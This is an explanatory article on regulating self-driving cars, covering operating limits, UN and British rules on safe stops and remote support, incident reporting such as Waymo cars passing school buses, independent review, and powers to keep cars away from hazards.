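Limits on where and when a car may drive can keep it out of situations it handles badly. They work best for things a map or clock can identify, such as freeways or school hours. Cones can appear anywhere, so the UN rules also require the car to respond safely when it reaches the edge of its operating conditions, and to stop safely if necessary. Those rules cover cars that need help less fully. In October, Britain suggested considering new requirements for what a car does when it expects remote support and doesn't get it, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

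Reporting is most useful when it includes mistakes that hurt nobody. The American reporting order covers certain crashes, so it was a poor way to find out that Waymo's cars had wrongly passed school buses without hitting anyone. Austin's school district had to tell NHTSA about those incidents. The UN rules call for quick reports of serious events and regular reports on broader trends. Consumer Reports wants American reports to include the miles driven and whether the car used remote assistance. Those details would have helped outsiders judge Waymo's correction.

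Independent reviewers can ask about situations the maker didn't choose to test. They need the recordings as well as the written argument, because a summary of 3,000 correct answers wouldn't show that the questions were easy.

If a danger emerges anyway, someone needs the power to keep the cars away from it while engineers find the cause. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at busy times, the company was free to refuse. Once the British Act is in force, the transport secretary will be able to impose such a limit on suspicion of an offence and let the cars keep operating elsewhere.
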